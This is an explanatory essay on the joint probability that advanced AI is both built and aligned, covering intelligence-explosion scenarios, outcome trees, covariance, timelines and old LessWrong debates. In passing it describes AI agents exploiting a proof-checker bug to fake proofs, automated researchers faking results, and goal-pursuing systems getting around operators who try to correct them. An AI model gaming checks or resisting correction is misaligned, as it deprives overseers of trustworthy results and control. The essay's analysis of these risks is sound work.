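# The chance that advanced AI is both built and made safe, and what it implies for strategy

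## The two steps and the outcomes they can produce

Since at least the 1950s, some scientists have taken seriously the possibility that people will build a machine able to design better machines than they can. For this to be good for humanity, someone has to build the machine, and, separately, it has to pursue aims that people find acceptable. Both steps are uncertain, and decisions about when to launch a system or which research to fund depend on how likely each step is and which comes first.

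The capability step, C, is the event that someone builds an AI system powerful enough to drive its own further improvement. The alignment step, A, is the event that the launched system pursues aims compatible with human survival and flourishing. A system is launched when its builders let it act, or improve itself, beyond the point where they can count on stopping it. The favourable outcome requires both steps, so its chance is the joint probability J = P(C) × P(A|C), the chance that someone builds the system times the chance that it is aligned given that someone has built it. The second probability is conditional on C because the two steps are not independent.

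C needs a date, since "within twenty years" and "ever" are different events with different probabilities. A describes the system's aims, not the outcome. If "aligned" meant "ended well", the claim that misaligned systems are dangerous would be true by definition.

The statistician I. J. Good discussed both steps in one passage. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine good enough to design a better one would set off an "explosion", and that the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1966) later defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and called it the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. A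 Gizmodo article points out that people who quote this sentence usually leave out the condition. Even Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ends the quotation just before it.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, separates the question of whether a human-level or superhuman mind is created from the question of whether that mind benefits the world. He calls a system that meets both conditions "Friendly AI."

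### Why the first launch matters more than usual

Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge cracks, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is better. A self-improving AI system could be harder to correct this way, because it might become more capable while people study what went wrong. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the simplest form of this process in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*: machines make themselves smarter, the smarter machines find further ways to improve, and human intelligence soon falls far behind.

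How soon depends on returns, which Yudkowsky explains with the first nuclear reactor, run by Enrico Fermi's team in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by causing fission. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was this slow because fission products emit roughly 0.6% of the neutrons with a delay. If the neutrons released at once had reached a k of 1.0006 alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could run the reactor for 28 minutes because he understood it well enough to predict what each movement of the control rod would do.

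For an AI system, k measures how much ability the system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky, who says he is not arguing by analogy, describes what different values might look like. In an "intelligence fizzle", these gains shrink so fast that self-improvement peters out. Engineers might build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and still see little change, because the easy discoveries are gone. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, perhaps until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, and people have some chance to react. In an "intelligence explosion", one system rewrites its own software or gets far more hardware, and pulls ahead before anyone has time to build a new chip factory.

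The first launch gets special weight mostly because of the explosion case. If growth is more like combustion, a badly aimed system at one company would be a grave accident, but there would still be other companies, other AI systems and governments able to respond. In a fizzle, C never happens, however much useful AI people have. These cases are theory from 2013. They help show what the two-step picture depends on, but they aren't evidence about which case is real.

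Speed is only part of the problem. Unlike a pile of uranium bricks, which doesn't push back against its control rods, a system that pursues goals has reason to get around whatever stands in their way, and that may include an operator trying to correct them. Yudkowsky says explicitly that a rapid takeoff is neither good nor bad in itself, because the outcome depends on the goals the system has when it happens. The alignment step is about getting those goals right, and in an intelligence explosion people may get only one attempt.

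### The outcome tree

Together the two steps give three possible ends.

```
Does anyone build the system by the chosen date?
|
|-- No ....... no such system                1 - P(C)
|
|-- Yes ...... is it aligned at launch?
               |
               |-- No ... built, misaligned   P(C) x [1 - P(A|C)]
               |
               |-- Yes .. built, aligned      P(C) x P(A|C) = J
```

If there were a 60% chance that someone builds the system and a 50% chance that it is aligned if built, there would be a 40% chance of no system, a 30% chance of a misaligned one and a 30% chance of an aligned one. These figures are invented for illustration.

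"No such system" is an outcome with a value of its own, like the others. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of building the system from 60% to 40% and leaves the chance that it is aligned, if it is built, at 50%. The chances of a misaligned system and of an aligned one each fall from 30% to 20%, and the chance of no such system rises from 40% to 60%. We can't judge whether the policy is good or bad without saying how much a world without the system is worth.

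People have disagreed from the start about how good or bad the outcome would be if advanced AI were not built. According to Gizmodo, Good opened his paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Anyone who agrees with him would expect a slow disaster without it. Someone who expects humanity to do reasonably well on its own would rank that outcome far above misaligned AI, and perhaps not very far below aligned AI.

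The branch may also be temporary. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes people as "avoiding" the problem when they do not build superintelligent agents (AI systems that greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task and act on their own) and look elsewhere for similar benefits. Carlsmith observes that people must then either prevent such agents permanently or eventually succeed or fail at managing them. So part of the value of having no system by a given date depends on what people do with the time, including whether they build a safer one later.

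P(A|C) also depends heavily on the standard used to separate "aligned" from "misaligned" AI. Carlsmith says that, from reading Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he first pictured an aligned AI as one to which people would happily give almost unlimited power. He now thinks that is the wrong test. He asks instead whether people avoid a takeover flagrantly contrary to human intentions and interests, and can safely get the main benefits of the technology. This test is easier to pass, so a forecaster who uses it should report a higher P(A|C) than one who uses the unlimited-power test, even if they agree about every technical fact.

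Carlsmith also has a category that the tree lacks, "handling" the problem, in which people use superintelligent agents only in restricted ways and forgo some of the benefits. Such a system might have poor aims but do no great harm because its restrictions hold. If we classify systems in the tree by their aims, this one is misaligned, even though the outcome could be far from catastrophic. Conversely, people could misuse a well-aligned system, so a good future needs further steps after these two.

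### Three possible orders

The tree leaves out when people do the safety work. There are three possibilities.

*Method before capability.* In this outcome, researchers have a usable alignment method before anyone can build the system. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* places research on Friendly AI before the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work) and treats the remaining safety research as a variable. For the method to be used, the people who can build the system must know about it, trust it and accept any delay or loss of performance it causes.

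*Capability, then safety work, then launch.* The builders have the system and hold it back while they finish making it safe. This deployment pause lets them study the actual system instead of guessing at its design, but they may not have the time or staff to do so. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* suggests that AGI researchers imagine an "AI-Manhattan Project", with resources to match the difficulty and plenty left over for safety. The alternative is an "AI-Kitty Hawk", named after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, in which a few people in a basement stumble on the last missing insight. Such a small group seems unlikely to run a long safety programme before switching the system on.

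In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AGI project on the brink of disaster and showing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with a very high level of concern from the start. He was judging projects that did not yet exist, but if he was right, a pause mainly helps builders who prepared for one long before they needed it.

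*Launch before safety.* The builders start the system with the alignment problem unsolved. This is the worst order, but it does not always lead to the misaligned branch. The system's aims might be acceptable by luck, or as a side effect of how the builders made it. If growth is slow enough, people may be able to repair a bad system after launch. In the explosion case, they would probably have to rely on luck.

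### An early estimate, and what it estimated

An argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, shows how people came to estimate such chances by multiplying factors. In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics, posting as Multifoliaterose, published a series of criticisms of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute (SIAI). *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) argued that Yudkowsky's statements about the importance of his own work put people off thinking about threats to human survival. *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) followed on 19 August and pressed the point harder. (In 2014 the author added a note to both posts: the institute had changed a great deal, and the criticisms no longer applied to it.)

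In the comments under the August 19 post, the critic told Yudkowsky that his chance of "succeeding in playing a critical role on the Friendly AI project" was less than one in a billion. The critic's reason was that Yudkowsky had greatly underestimated how hard the task was. Another commenter answered with a rough calculation from three numbers:

- 10% that AGI proves easy enough to build within a few decades;
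- 1% that, in that case, a team of "supergeniuses" could get to a Friendly version before anyone built another kind;
- 10%, independent of the other two, that Yudkowsky manages to assemble a team like that.

The product of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.10 is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred thousand times the critic's figure. The commenter called these inputs conservative and did not see how quibbling over them would close the gap. The critic replied that similar remarks could justify nearly anything.

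The product estimates only the chance that one particular team, recruited by one particular person, builds a Friendly AI before anyone else builds AGI, and does so within a few decades. This differs from the chance of a good outcome for the world. If "easy enough to build" is read generously as "somebody builds it", the probabilities in the tree are 90% that no system is built by then, 0.01% that Yudkowsky's team builds an aligned one, and 9.99% that somebody else builds the system. The calculation doesn't cover whether somebody else's system is aligned, so on these inputs J could lie anywhere between 0.01% and 10%. The 1% figure also combines several conditions: that the team is able to build the system at all, that it solves alignment, and that it wins the race.

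In another thread, a commenter split the critic's claim into just two pieces, the chance that someone creates AGI in the not-too-distant future and the chance that Yudkowsky plays a critical role if so. The commenter put the first at 80% but would go as low as 1% for the sake of argument. Even at 1%, the second would have to be one in ten million for the two to multiply to one in a billion. If ten critical roles were assigned at random, that would take a hundred million candidates as well qualified as Yudkowsky, and the commenter counted only 3.3 million people in all computing and mathematical occupations.

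The critic fairly replied to the random draw that researchers in pure mathematics differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude, so the number of researchers is not very informative. A deeper objection was that the calculation assumed Friendly AI would arrive before the unfriendly kind. In the notation used above, the commenter had set P(A|C) to 1 without noticing. The critic also declined to discuss the chance of AGI until the commenter specified how many years "not-too-distant future" meant. Another participant disputed the commenter's claim that putting the chance of AGI in that period below 1% would show severe overconfidence. This participant argued that the chances for all periods must add up to the chance that anyone ever creates AI, so some fifty-year windows must have a very small chance.

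In perhaps the most useful reply in that thread, a commenter split the claim into three factors to be multiplied: the chance that anyone ever creates Friendly AI, the chance that the institute contributed if so, and the chance that Yudkowsky contributed if the institute did. The commenter gave no estimate, but asked which factor accounted for most of the one-in-a-billion. The first factor is J, with no time limit. Someone who thinks that factor is tiny is pessimistic about the whole world's prospects, while someone who thinks only the last is tiny just doubts Yudkowsky's part in them.

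In a follow-up published on 1 October 2010, *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, the critic listed stating such a figure before giving the reasons for it as a mistake, and narrowed the claim. The one-in-a-billion figure was meant only for an attempt by Yudkowsky and at most a dozen collaborators to build, on their own, a Friendly AI that then improves itself explosively. It did not cover his advocacy and networking. This partly answers the commenter who had allowed for any critical role in the field. It is a much weaker answer to the estimate of one in ten thousand, which was already about a team that Yudkowsky would assemble himself.

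## How the two probabilities combine

The LessWrong estimate of one in ten thousand came from multiplying three numbers, one of which its author called independent of the other two. Probabilities can be multiplied even when the events aren't independent, as long as each factor is the probability of its event given that the earlier events have happened. This is the chain rule of probability, and J = P(C) × P(A|C) is its two-step form.

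Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. (The figures in these examples are invented.) In 60 of them someone builds the system by the chosen date, and in 39 of those 60 the system is aligned. Then P(C) is 0.60, P(A|C) is 39/60 or 0.65, and their product, J, is 0.39. The 40 futures without a system are not counted in P(A|C).

Forecasters can easily get this factor wrong because they tend to picture a typical future when asked how likely alignment is. Compared with a typical future, the futures in which somebody builds the system may have more money for AI research, fiercer rivalry between companies, or technical problems that turned out easier than expected, and all of these affect alignment too. A better approach is to suppose that somebody has built the system by, say, 2040, work out what else is probably true of that world, and then estimate the chance that the system is aligned.

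### A two-world example

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of one half to each of two possible worlds. In the "easy" world, AI systems are fairly simple to understand and control, which helps people both build and align them. In the "hard" world, people do badly at both.

| | Chance that someone builds it | Chance that it is aligned, if built | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
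| Hard world | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

J is 0.39, the average of the last column. Multiplying the two averages, 0.6 and 0.5, gives only 0.30.

The chain rule still works here, but using 0.5 as P(A|C) is a mistake. The easy world contributes 0.45 of the 0.60 chance that the system is built, and the hard world contributes 0.15. So learning that someone has built the system raises the chance that we live in the easy world from 50% to 75%. P(A|C) is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and P(A and C) is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39.

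If the two alignment figures are swapped, one world has developers racing each other, likely both to build the system and to neglect safety. In the other, developers work more slowly and carefully without a race.

| | Chance that someone builds it | Chance that it is aligned, if built | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race world | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Calm world | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

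The averages of the first two columns haven't changed, but J has fallen to 0.21. With the easy and hard worlds, the chance of an aligned system is 39% and the chance of a misaligned one is 21%. With the race and calm worlds, the chances are 21% and 39%. A forecaster who reports only "60% that someone builds it, 50% that alignment goes well" could have either situation in mind.

The gap between J and the product of the averages is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

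J = average P(C) × average P(A|C) + covariance

Both averages weight each possible world by its probability. The covariance is the average, weighted the same way, of the product of the two figures' differences from their averages. Both figures are 0.3 above average in the easy world and 0.3 below in the hard world, so the product is 0.09 in each. The covariance is therefore also 0.09, which equals the gap between 0.30 and 0.39. In the race and calm worlds, one figure is above average when the other is below, so the covariance is −0.09.

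The gap can be large only if both probabilities vary a lot between worlds. If P(C) were 0.65 in the easy world and 0.55 in the hard one, with the same alignment figures as before, the covariance would be only 0.015. Influences that push the gap in opposite directions can also cancel out. If all four worlds in the two tables were equally likely, J would be exactly 0.30.

### Bounds when nobody knows the dependence

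Sometimes the two forecasts come from different people. One group estimates the chance that someone builds the system. Another estimates the chance that a usable alignment method exists in time, an event we can call M. Unlike A, M can happen in a world where nobody builds the system, so its probability is not conditional on C. If nobody knows how the two events are related, we can still put limits on the chance that both happen:

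- It is at least P(C) + P(M) − 1, or zero if that sum is negative.
- It is at most the smaller of P(C) and P(M).

If P(C) is 0.6 and P(M) is 0.5, then out of 100 futures, 60 have the system and 50 have the method. Only 40 futures lack the system, so at least 10 of the 50 with the method must also have the system, and at most all 50 do. The chance of both is between 0.1 and 0.5, and it is 0.3 if the two are independent. If someone builds the system, the chance that the builders have a method available is between one in six and five in six.

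Assuming independence can be a far bigger mistake when both events are unlikely. If P(C) and P(M) are both 0.05, multiplying them gives 0.0025, but the true chance that both happen could be as high as 0.05, which is twenty times as large.

These limits apply to the chance that the system and the method both exist, which is not quite J. Builders might ignore the method or apply it badly, and a system built without it might turn out aligned by luck. Suppose the system is aligned 80% of the time when the method exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't. In the worst case above, J is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.13. In the best case, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

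Knowing even just the direction of the dependence narrows the range. The chance of both is 0.3–0.5 if the method is more likely to exist in worlds where someone builds the system, and 0.1–0.3 if it is less likely to exist there. It is therefore useful to identify what could change both probabilities at once, and in which directions.

### Causes that affect both steps

Competitive pressure is probably the clearest case of a negative covariance. Rivals spend more and move faster, which raises the chance that someone builds the system by a given date, and each has reason to cut safety work that would make it lose the lead. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study written mostly at Google DeepMind, describes a mechanism behind this called "military–economic adaptationism". States and companies that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those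 that refuse tend to lose influence or disappear. Over time this favours technologies that help in the competition, whether or not they improve human welfare. The same pressure could override attempts to slow down.

**Competent institutions** should raise P(A|C), for example by requiring safety tests before release and reports of accidents. Their effect on P(C) is harder to predict. Genewein and colleagues describe governance both as a brake and as a way of steering. Licensing rules and mandatory evaluations set requirements that developers must meet before scaling up further, and a visible accident or near miss could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible. Where institutions mainly act as a brake, they lower P(C) while raising P(A|C), so the covariance is negative, but P(C) may hardly change where they mainly steer. A society that is good at regulating may also be good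 at building power stations and running large research projects, which would push the covariance in the positive direction.

Institutions in one country can also backfire. Genewein and colleagues warn that development could move to places with weaker oversight. P(C) might then stay about the same while P(A|C) falls, because a less careful developer would build advanced AI first.

Short timelines raise the chance that someone builds the system by a fixed date and leave less time for safety research. This suggests a negative covariance, although the effect mostly disappears if C means that the system is ever built, rather than built by 2040. Timelines also affect who builds the system and the society it arrives in. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2035. By then, AI at today's level or better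 will have had a decade to spread through the economy. The United States will probably still be first to develop transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution), but there is a substantial chance that China leads, especially if it can make its own chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading American developers. A forecaster with a view on how careful each possible developer would be therefore can't just add ten years of safety research to today's world.

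**AI that speeds up research** could raise both probabilities, and so produce a positive covariance, but only if it helps with alignment as well as capability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. The study set AI researchers to work on ten known alignment failures and compared them with 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure in question. It found that AI researchers can mitigate such failures, but it used only tasks where public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure success. It didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it checked for lost ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

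*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, which lack a clear test of success, and that many of these are hard to supervise. If developers use one generation of AI agents to work out how to align the next, the agents' work might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

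This matters for the covariance because a failure people know about also affects P(C). If developers can see that they have no solution for the next system, they can decide not to build it. If they wrongly believe they have one, they go ahead and build a misaligned system. So AI that produces persuasive but flawed safety research could raise P(C) while lowering P(A|C). The current evidence for automated alignment comes from the tasks that are easiest to check, so it doesn't justify optimism about the harder ones.

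**Methods that serve both steps** point towards a positive covariance. Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, could be one such method. Weaker models split a hard task into manageable parts, and developers use the combined answers to train a stronger model. They hope to gain ability at each round without losing alignment. Better evaluation would also help both steps. Self-improvement needs a reliable signal of what counts as an improvement. Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to provide one for general abilities beyond the human level, or how to ensure that systems stay safe as they pass that level.

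In one case study, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The bug hurt capability, because the cheating produced no real proofs, and safety, because the checker rewarded behaviour that nobody wanted, so a better checker would have helped with both.

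### How alignment problems could slow capability

Genewein and colleagues suggest that alignment difficulties may also hold back capability directly, at least to some degree, because unsafe or uncontrollable systems are of limited use for automated research or deployment. If a company runs thousands of automated researchers and some of them fake their results, people have to check the work, and much of the gain in speed disappears. In that case, advanced AI is harder to build in worlds where alignment is hard, as in the easy and hard worlds above. P(A|C) is then higher than the average chance of alignment across all worlds.

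The suggestion is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how strong the effect is. It also concerns a weaker standard than A, because a system only needs to be reliable enough to do useful research, perhaps under supervision. Such a system could still pursue harmful aims once it became much more powerful. The bottleneck would then filter out the most obviously untrustworthy systems but not those whose problems appear later.

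The same study assumes that people will solve alignment well enough, so that it can focus on technology, but stresses that this is far from certain. A forecaster who bases the probability of building the system on such a study is estimating something closer to P(C|M), the chance of building it given that a usable method exists. The chain rule also gives the chance of both as P(M) × P(C|M). If P(M) is 0.5 and P(C|M) is 0.8, the chance of both is 0.40. If P(C) is 0.6, the chance that the method exists given that the system is built is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities, 0.8 and 0.67, would give 0.53, which is too high because each already assumes that the other step has succeeded.

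Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the link between alignment and capability further, arguing that a system that can't align its successor has good reason not to build one. This challenges an assumption in many arguments for AI risk, that a capable system with goals will improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI might take apart the hardware that the first one runs on. Giving the new AI the same goal doesn't necessarily help, because if each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the new one is a stronger competitor.

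In Salib's account, whether an AI system refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to do so, to recognise the danger, and to align the improved version. Salib thinks roughly human-level intelligence is enough to recognise the danger, while alignment remains difficult even for humans. He therefore predicts that progress will pause around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that AI systems may be able to cooperate more easily than people can to avoid an arms race among themselves.

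The last condition in his prediction is a big assumption. Salib accepts that people could build dangerous superintelligent systems without any help from AI. Developers also don't have to wait for a system to decide to improve itself. Genewein and colleagues note that current systems already speed up AI research, for instance by making coding faster. A system could also become more capable by running faster or on more hardware, which needn't involve giving a successor new goals. According to the DeepMind study, progress is unlikely to stall at exactly the human level, because several obstacles would all have to prove insurmountable. With low confidence, the study predicts that progress will either level off before that point or continue fairly smoothly beyond it.

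A further problem with using this argument to raise P(A|C) is that the system would only need to preserve its own goals, which might not be human goals. If a misaligned system worked out how to pass its goals on safely, the obstacle to self-improvement would be gone and the outcome would be C without A. The difficulty of alignment could therefore lower P(C) without making the systems that do get built any more likely to share human goals.

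### When raising P(A|C) doesn't raise J

J is the product of P(C) and P(A|C), so an action that raises one factor can still lower J if it reduces the other. If P(C) is 0.6 and P(A|C) is 0.5, J is 0.30. A strict safety rule that raises P(A|C) to 0.75 but reduces P(C) to 0.4 leaves J at 0.30. If the rule reduces P(C) to 0.3 instead, J falls to 0.225. Such a rule raises J only if the proportional gain in P(A|C) more than makes up for the proportional loss in P(C). Here P(A|C) grows by half, so J falls if P(C) drops by more than a third.

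P(A|C) can rise even when no system has become safer. In the earlier example of the race and calm worlds, P(A|C) is 0.35 and J is 0.21. Suppose a treaty cuts the chance of building the system in the race world from 0.9 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. Systems built in the race world are still aligned 20% of the time, and those built in the calm world 80%. But a smaller share of the systems built now comes from the race world, so P(A|C) rises to 0.50. J falls to 0.15, because some of the systems the treaty prevents would have been aligned.

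The treaty may still be a very good idea, because it cuts the chance of a misaligned system from 39% to 15%. Whether J is the right thing to maximise depends on how much people value the other outcomes.

Safety work can also raise both factors. Suppose that in the hard world it makes AI systems trustworthy enough to help with research, so that P(C) rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and P(A|C) from 0.2 to 0.4. J then rises from 0.06 to 0.24. The chance of a misaligned system also rises, from 0.24 to 0.36, because the higher chance of building advanced AI outweighs the improvement in safety.

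## Which step is finished first

Much of P(A|C) comes down to timing, because an alignment method that researchers complete a year after the launch is no help at the launch. So it is useful to think of the two steps as two dates. Let T_C be the date on which someone first has the system, and T_A the date on which researchers complete a usable alignment method. If the builders hold the system back for a deployment pause of D years, the method is ready in time when

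T_A ≤ T_C + D

In the three possible orders, T_A falls before T_C, within the D years after it, or later than that. Below, "success" means only that the method is ready in time. The builders still have to use it, and rivals must not push them into ending the pause early.

### Constant yearly rates

The simplest version gives each step a constant yearly rate of completion, a for alignment and c for capability. A rate of 0.05 means that in any short period, such as a day, the chance of finishing is 0.05 times the length of the period in years. The average wait is then 1/0.05, or 20 years. Suppose that a is 0.05 and c is 0.10, so that alignment takes 20 years on average and capability takes 10. (All the figures in these examples are invented.)

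Failure requires capability to come first and alignment to remain unfinished for the whole pause.

- Capability comes first with probability c/(a+c), its share of the two rates added together. Here that is 0.10/0.15, or two thirds.
- The chance that alignment is still unfinished D years later is e^(−aD), where e is about 2.718. With a constant rate, it makes no difference how long researchers had already been working when the pause began.

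Multiplying these gives the chance of failure, so

P(success) = 1 − [c/(a+c)] × e^(−aD)

| | No pause | Two-year pause | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.05, c = 0.10 | 33% | 40% | 48% |
| Both rates halved | 33% | 37% | 41% |
| Only c halved | 50% | 55% | 61% |

Without a pause, halving both rates doesn't change the chance of success, because both waits double and the same step still finishes first. With a pause, halving both rates lowers the chance somewhat, because the pause still lasts two or five years and researchers get only half as much done in that time. Halving only the capability rate raises the chance from 33% to 50% without any pause, slightly more than a five-year pause achieves at the original rates.

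Each year of pause removes about 5% of the remaining chance of failure. At that rate, raising the chance of success to 90% would take a pause of about 38 years. A shorter pause would be enough if safety research went faster once researchers had the real system to study, which would mean a higher value of *a* in the formula during the pause.

With constant rates and no deadline, somebody eventually builds the system, so P(C) is 1 and J equals P(A|C). At the original rates, with no pause and a 20-year deadline, there is an 86% chance that someone builds the system and a 23% chance that someone builds it with the method ready. P(A|C) is then 27%, lower than the 33% without a deadline, because the deadline excludes the cases in which capability takes longest and alignment has the most time.

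### What constant, independent rates get wrong

A constant rate implies that researchers who have worked on alignment for 15 years are no closer to finishing than they were on the first day. But real research builds on earlier work, often in stages. Suppose alignment consists of four consecutive stages, each with a rate of 0.2. Each stage takes five years on average, so the total is still 20. If capability is unfinished when a stage begins, the stage has a 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds, chance of finishing first. The chance that all four stages finish before capability does is (2/3)^4, or about 20%, instead of 33%.

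When alignment work has many stages, the chance of success starts lower, but extra time raises it by a larger proportion. In this case, halving the capability rate raises the chance from 20% to 41%, roughly doubling it instead of increasing it by half. A five-year pause raises it from 20% to 32%.

Forecasts of the capability date don't fit a constant rate either. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. A constant rate with the same median would put that 80% between about 2 and 40 years. It would therefore cut off most of the long tail, where slow safety work has the best chance of finishing. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Ord, describes the 2038 median as the deadline for alignment and adds that Ord can't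 rule out a deadline nine months away.

Independence is a strong assumption too. A discovery that makes AI systems easier to understand might bring both dates forward. More seriously, researchers may be unable to finish the method until they can experiment on the system itself. In that case T_A can't come before T_C, and the chance of success with no pause is zero. If all the useful work starts at T_C, at the same rate of 0.05, a five-year pause gives only a 22% chance of success.

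### Serial research and economic growth

The two rates may also respond differently to money. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" is Friendly AI), Yudkowsky (2013) expected the outcome to depend mostly on a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI, and he thought faster economic growth would help unfriendly AI. He still believed that growth would be one of the main sources of human welfare in a world of steady technological progress.

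His reason was that alignment needs more serial work, meaning research whose stages must follow one another, so extra people can't shorten it much. He thought the most likely cause of failure was the number of successive insights needed for a theory of how an AI system can keep its goals stable while improving itself. Builders who don't care about stability can assemble a system from many pieces that separate teams develop at the same time, and they gain more from raw computing power. A richer world has more researchers and computers, so capability speeds up more than alignment does.

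Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment takes 20 years at any budget, while capability needs 40 units of effort. At one unit a year, capability takes 40 years, and the alignment method is ready 20 years early. The order switches at two units a year, when both take 20 years. At four units a year, capability takes 10 years, and the builders would need a ten-year pause to wait for the alignment method.

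The order can switch even if alignment is only partly serial. If only 10 of the 20 years are serial and the other 10 shrink as the budget grows, alignment takes 12.5 years at four units a year. A pause of two and a half years is then enough, and the order switches at three units instead of two. If none of the work is serial, alignment always takes half as long as capability, and no budget changes the order. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on how much of alignment is serial, and on capability being less serial.

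He anticipated the reply that economic growth also pays for more safety research and produces more brilliant people who might work on it. He said growth does the same for the rest of AI research, which can use the additional people more effectively. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to speed up growth. He was not proposing that anyone try to slow the economy, which he thought would be risky and ineffective.

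A commenter, Wei Dai, supported the conclusion with a calculation that doesn't depend on serial work. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world puts 10 units a year into the first and 1 into the second. Without growth, someone builds unfriendly AI in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year along with the economy, it takes about 35. In either case, researchers have done about 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work by then. Growth leaves less time for something to change the ratio between the two kinds of work.

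Yudkowsky thought the most likely such thing was the spread of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, which was growing faster than the economy. The commenter owencb called this perhaps the best single argument against economic growth, but pointed out that the movement's growth probably depends on the economy's. Extending Wei Dai's figures shows the effect of this dependence. If safety work grew by 15% a year regardless of the economy, it would reach 2,000 units in about 41 years, in time for the 100-year deadline but too late for the 35-year one. If economic growth of 5% raised that 15% to 20%, safety work would take about 33 years and just meet the 35-year deadline. Owencb expected each percentage point of economic growth to add somewhere between zero and one point to the movement's growth.

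### Is alignment really the more serial of the two?

Several people in Yudkowsky's thread doubted his premise. Owencb observed that institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide up work that looks serial. Jimrandomh thought the case for a serial bottleneck was stronger in computer chips than in Friendly AI, because chip research already had so much money that it had probably used up the gains from adding people, while hardly anyone was working on Friendly AI. If chips take 25 years to become good enough no matter how much anyone spends, alignment in the invented example above always finishes five years early.

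Vaniver suggested that people may tend to think of their own work as serial and other people's as easy to divide. As a test, he proposed asking whether you would rather have two copies of yourself working for six months or one working for a year, then asking the same about someone in another field and looking for a reason if the answers differ. Yudkowsky's evidence for the premise was mainly his own sense of what the research would be like, though neither Vaniver's suggestion nor the comparison with chips shows that Yudkowsky was wrong.

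Economic growth is also a poor measure of capability effort. Kawoomba, another commenter, noted that research is such a small part of the economy that almost anything can outweigh the effect of overall growth on it. A cold war between the United States and China might slow both economies and still speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for this to happen. He was much more confident about chips than about the economy. If computing power had grown at only 4–5% a year, he thought, humanity's chances would be much better, because the first advanced systems would run on weaker hardware and people would have more time to make themselves smarter first. The serial argument is considerably stronger for chips or AI budgets than for the whole economy, because it doesn't depend on the link between national income and AI research.

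### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who later worked on iterated amplification, thought the argument needed too many things to be true at once. He listed five in the same thread:

1. Whether AI is friendly matters more for future welfare than anything else.
2. Advanced AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work is already under way.
3. The outcome depends mainly on whether researchers have a suitable theory of stable goals.
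4. Compared with building unfriendly AI, the main difficulty in developing that theory is its serial depth.
5. A 1% rise in economic activity this year noticeably changes how parallel the relevant AI work is.

Christiano saw no way to defend giving any of these five conditions a probability above one half, and he put the chance of all five below 1%. Five probabilities of one half multiply to about 3%, so he must have thought at least some of the conditions were less likely than one half. Yudkowsky answered that almost any event looks improbable once someone splits it into enough conditions.

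The second condition looks much more likely to hold now than it did in 2013. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. But the conditions about theory and serial depth are still just as disputable, and most of the argument depends on them.

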